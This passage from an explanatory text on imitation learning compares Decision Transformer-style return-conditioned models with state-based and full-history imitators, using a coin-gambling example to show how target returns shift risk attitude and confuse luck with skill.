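A private target is harder to supply, because often only the person knows it. Someone who wants to win 150 and someone who wants to win 200 may play identically until they reach 150. If they do, an imitator couldn't tell them apart using the record of the evening so far, but it might using records of earlier evenings, if each person usually has the same target.

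### Asking for a return

Another family of imitators receives a number that looks very much like Bob's distance to his threshold. The best-known example is the Decision Transformer, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021. As *ACT* (2023) explains, it labels each step of a recorded episode with the return-to-go, the sum of the rewards from that step to the end. A transformer learns to predict the action from these labels and the history. To use it, we choose a target return and subtract each reward as it arrives, so the network always receives

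target return − running total.

According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a small network given only the current state and the return-to-go does as well on most standard robot-control data sets.

For a fixed target, this input contains the same information as the running total. But in training, it is calculated from future rewards instead of past ones. Ann plays safe when she is behind, so her return-to-go in s is then 4. She gambles when she is ahead, so it is then 0 or 10. Bob's return-to-go is also 4 when he plays safe and 0 or 10 when he gambles, and each value is as common for him as for her. A small network trained on either person therefore learns to play safe when the return-to-go is 4 and to gamble when it is 0 or 10.

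Whom it imitates then depends on the target we choose. If it treats an unfamiliar number like the nearest familiar one, it plays as follows:

| Target | Still needed when behind | Still needed when ahead | Plays like |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4: safe | −6: risky | Ann |
| 9.5 | 9.5: risky | −0.5: risky | a risk-neutral player |
| 14 | 14: risky | 4: safe | Bob |

An engineer who set the target to Ann's actual average of 9.5 would get a player who always gambles. A full Decision Transformer could do better, because it also receives the earlier numbers and could use the drop between them to work out what the coin paid. It would then be using the history, like any other sequence model.

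Return-conditioned models also don't distinguish luck from skill. Suppose a player can take a guaranteed 4 or a long shot that returns 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. Even if the demonstrators take the long shot only 1% of the time, every recorded return of 10 comes from it, so a model conditioned on a return of 10 will always choose the long shot and average 1 instead of 4. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) gives a similar gambling example and points out that such models fail there even with infinite data.

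The survey explains that asking the model for a high return favours actions with a small chance of a very good result over actions with a good average. The model therefore seeks risk even if no demonstrator did. The problem disappears when almost nothing is left to chance, but attitudes to risk hardly matter then. *ACT* replaces the return-to-go with an estimate of how much better an action is than the demonstrator's average behaviour in the same state. This removes the effect of luck, but it compares averages, so it leaves out the demonstrator's attitude to risk.

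### Three designs compared

The table compares three imitators that all know the time step:

| | Current state | State and running total | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can match the average return | yes | yes | yes |
| Can match the return distribution | only if memory of rewards doesn't matter | yes | yes, if the record shows the rewards |
| Can reproduce choices based on streaks, resets or past offers | no | no | yes, if they are in the record |
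| Situations in the 20-round evening | 20 | at most 2,020 | about 1.5 quadrillion |
| What someone has to specify | nothing more | the reward | nothing more, but the record must be complete |
| How it fails | averages choices made at different totals | averages choices that depend on something else, or adds up the wrong reward | repeats its own actions, or meets histories unlike the recorded ones |

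Failures are also easier to notice in some designs than in others. If the current state or the running total is not enough, the person's choices look random, which suggests that something is missing. A full-history imitator that has learned to copy predicts recorded choices very well, so we can find the error only by letting it play whole episodes and comparing its returns and choices with the person's.
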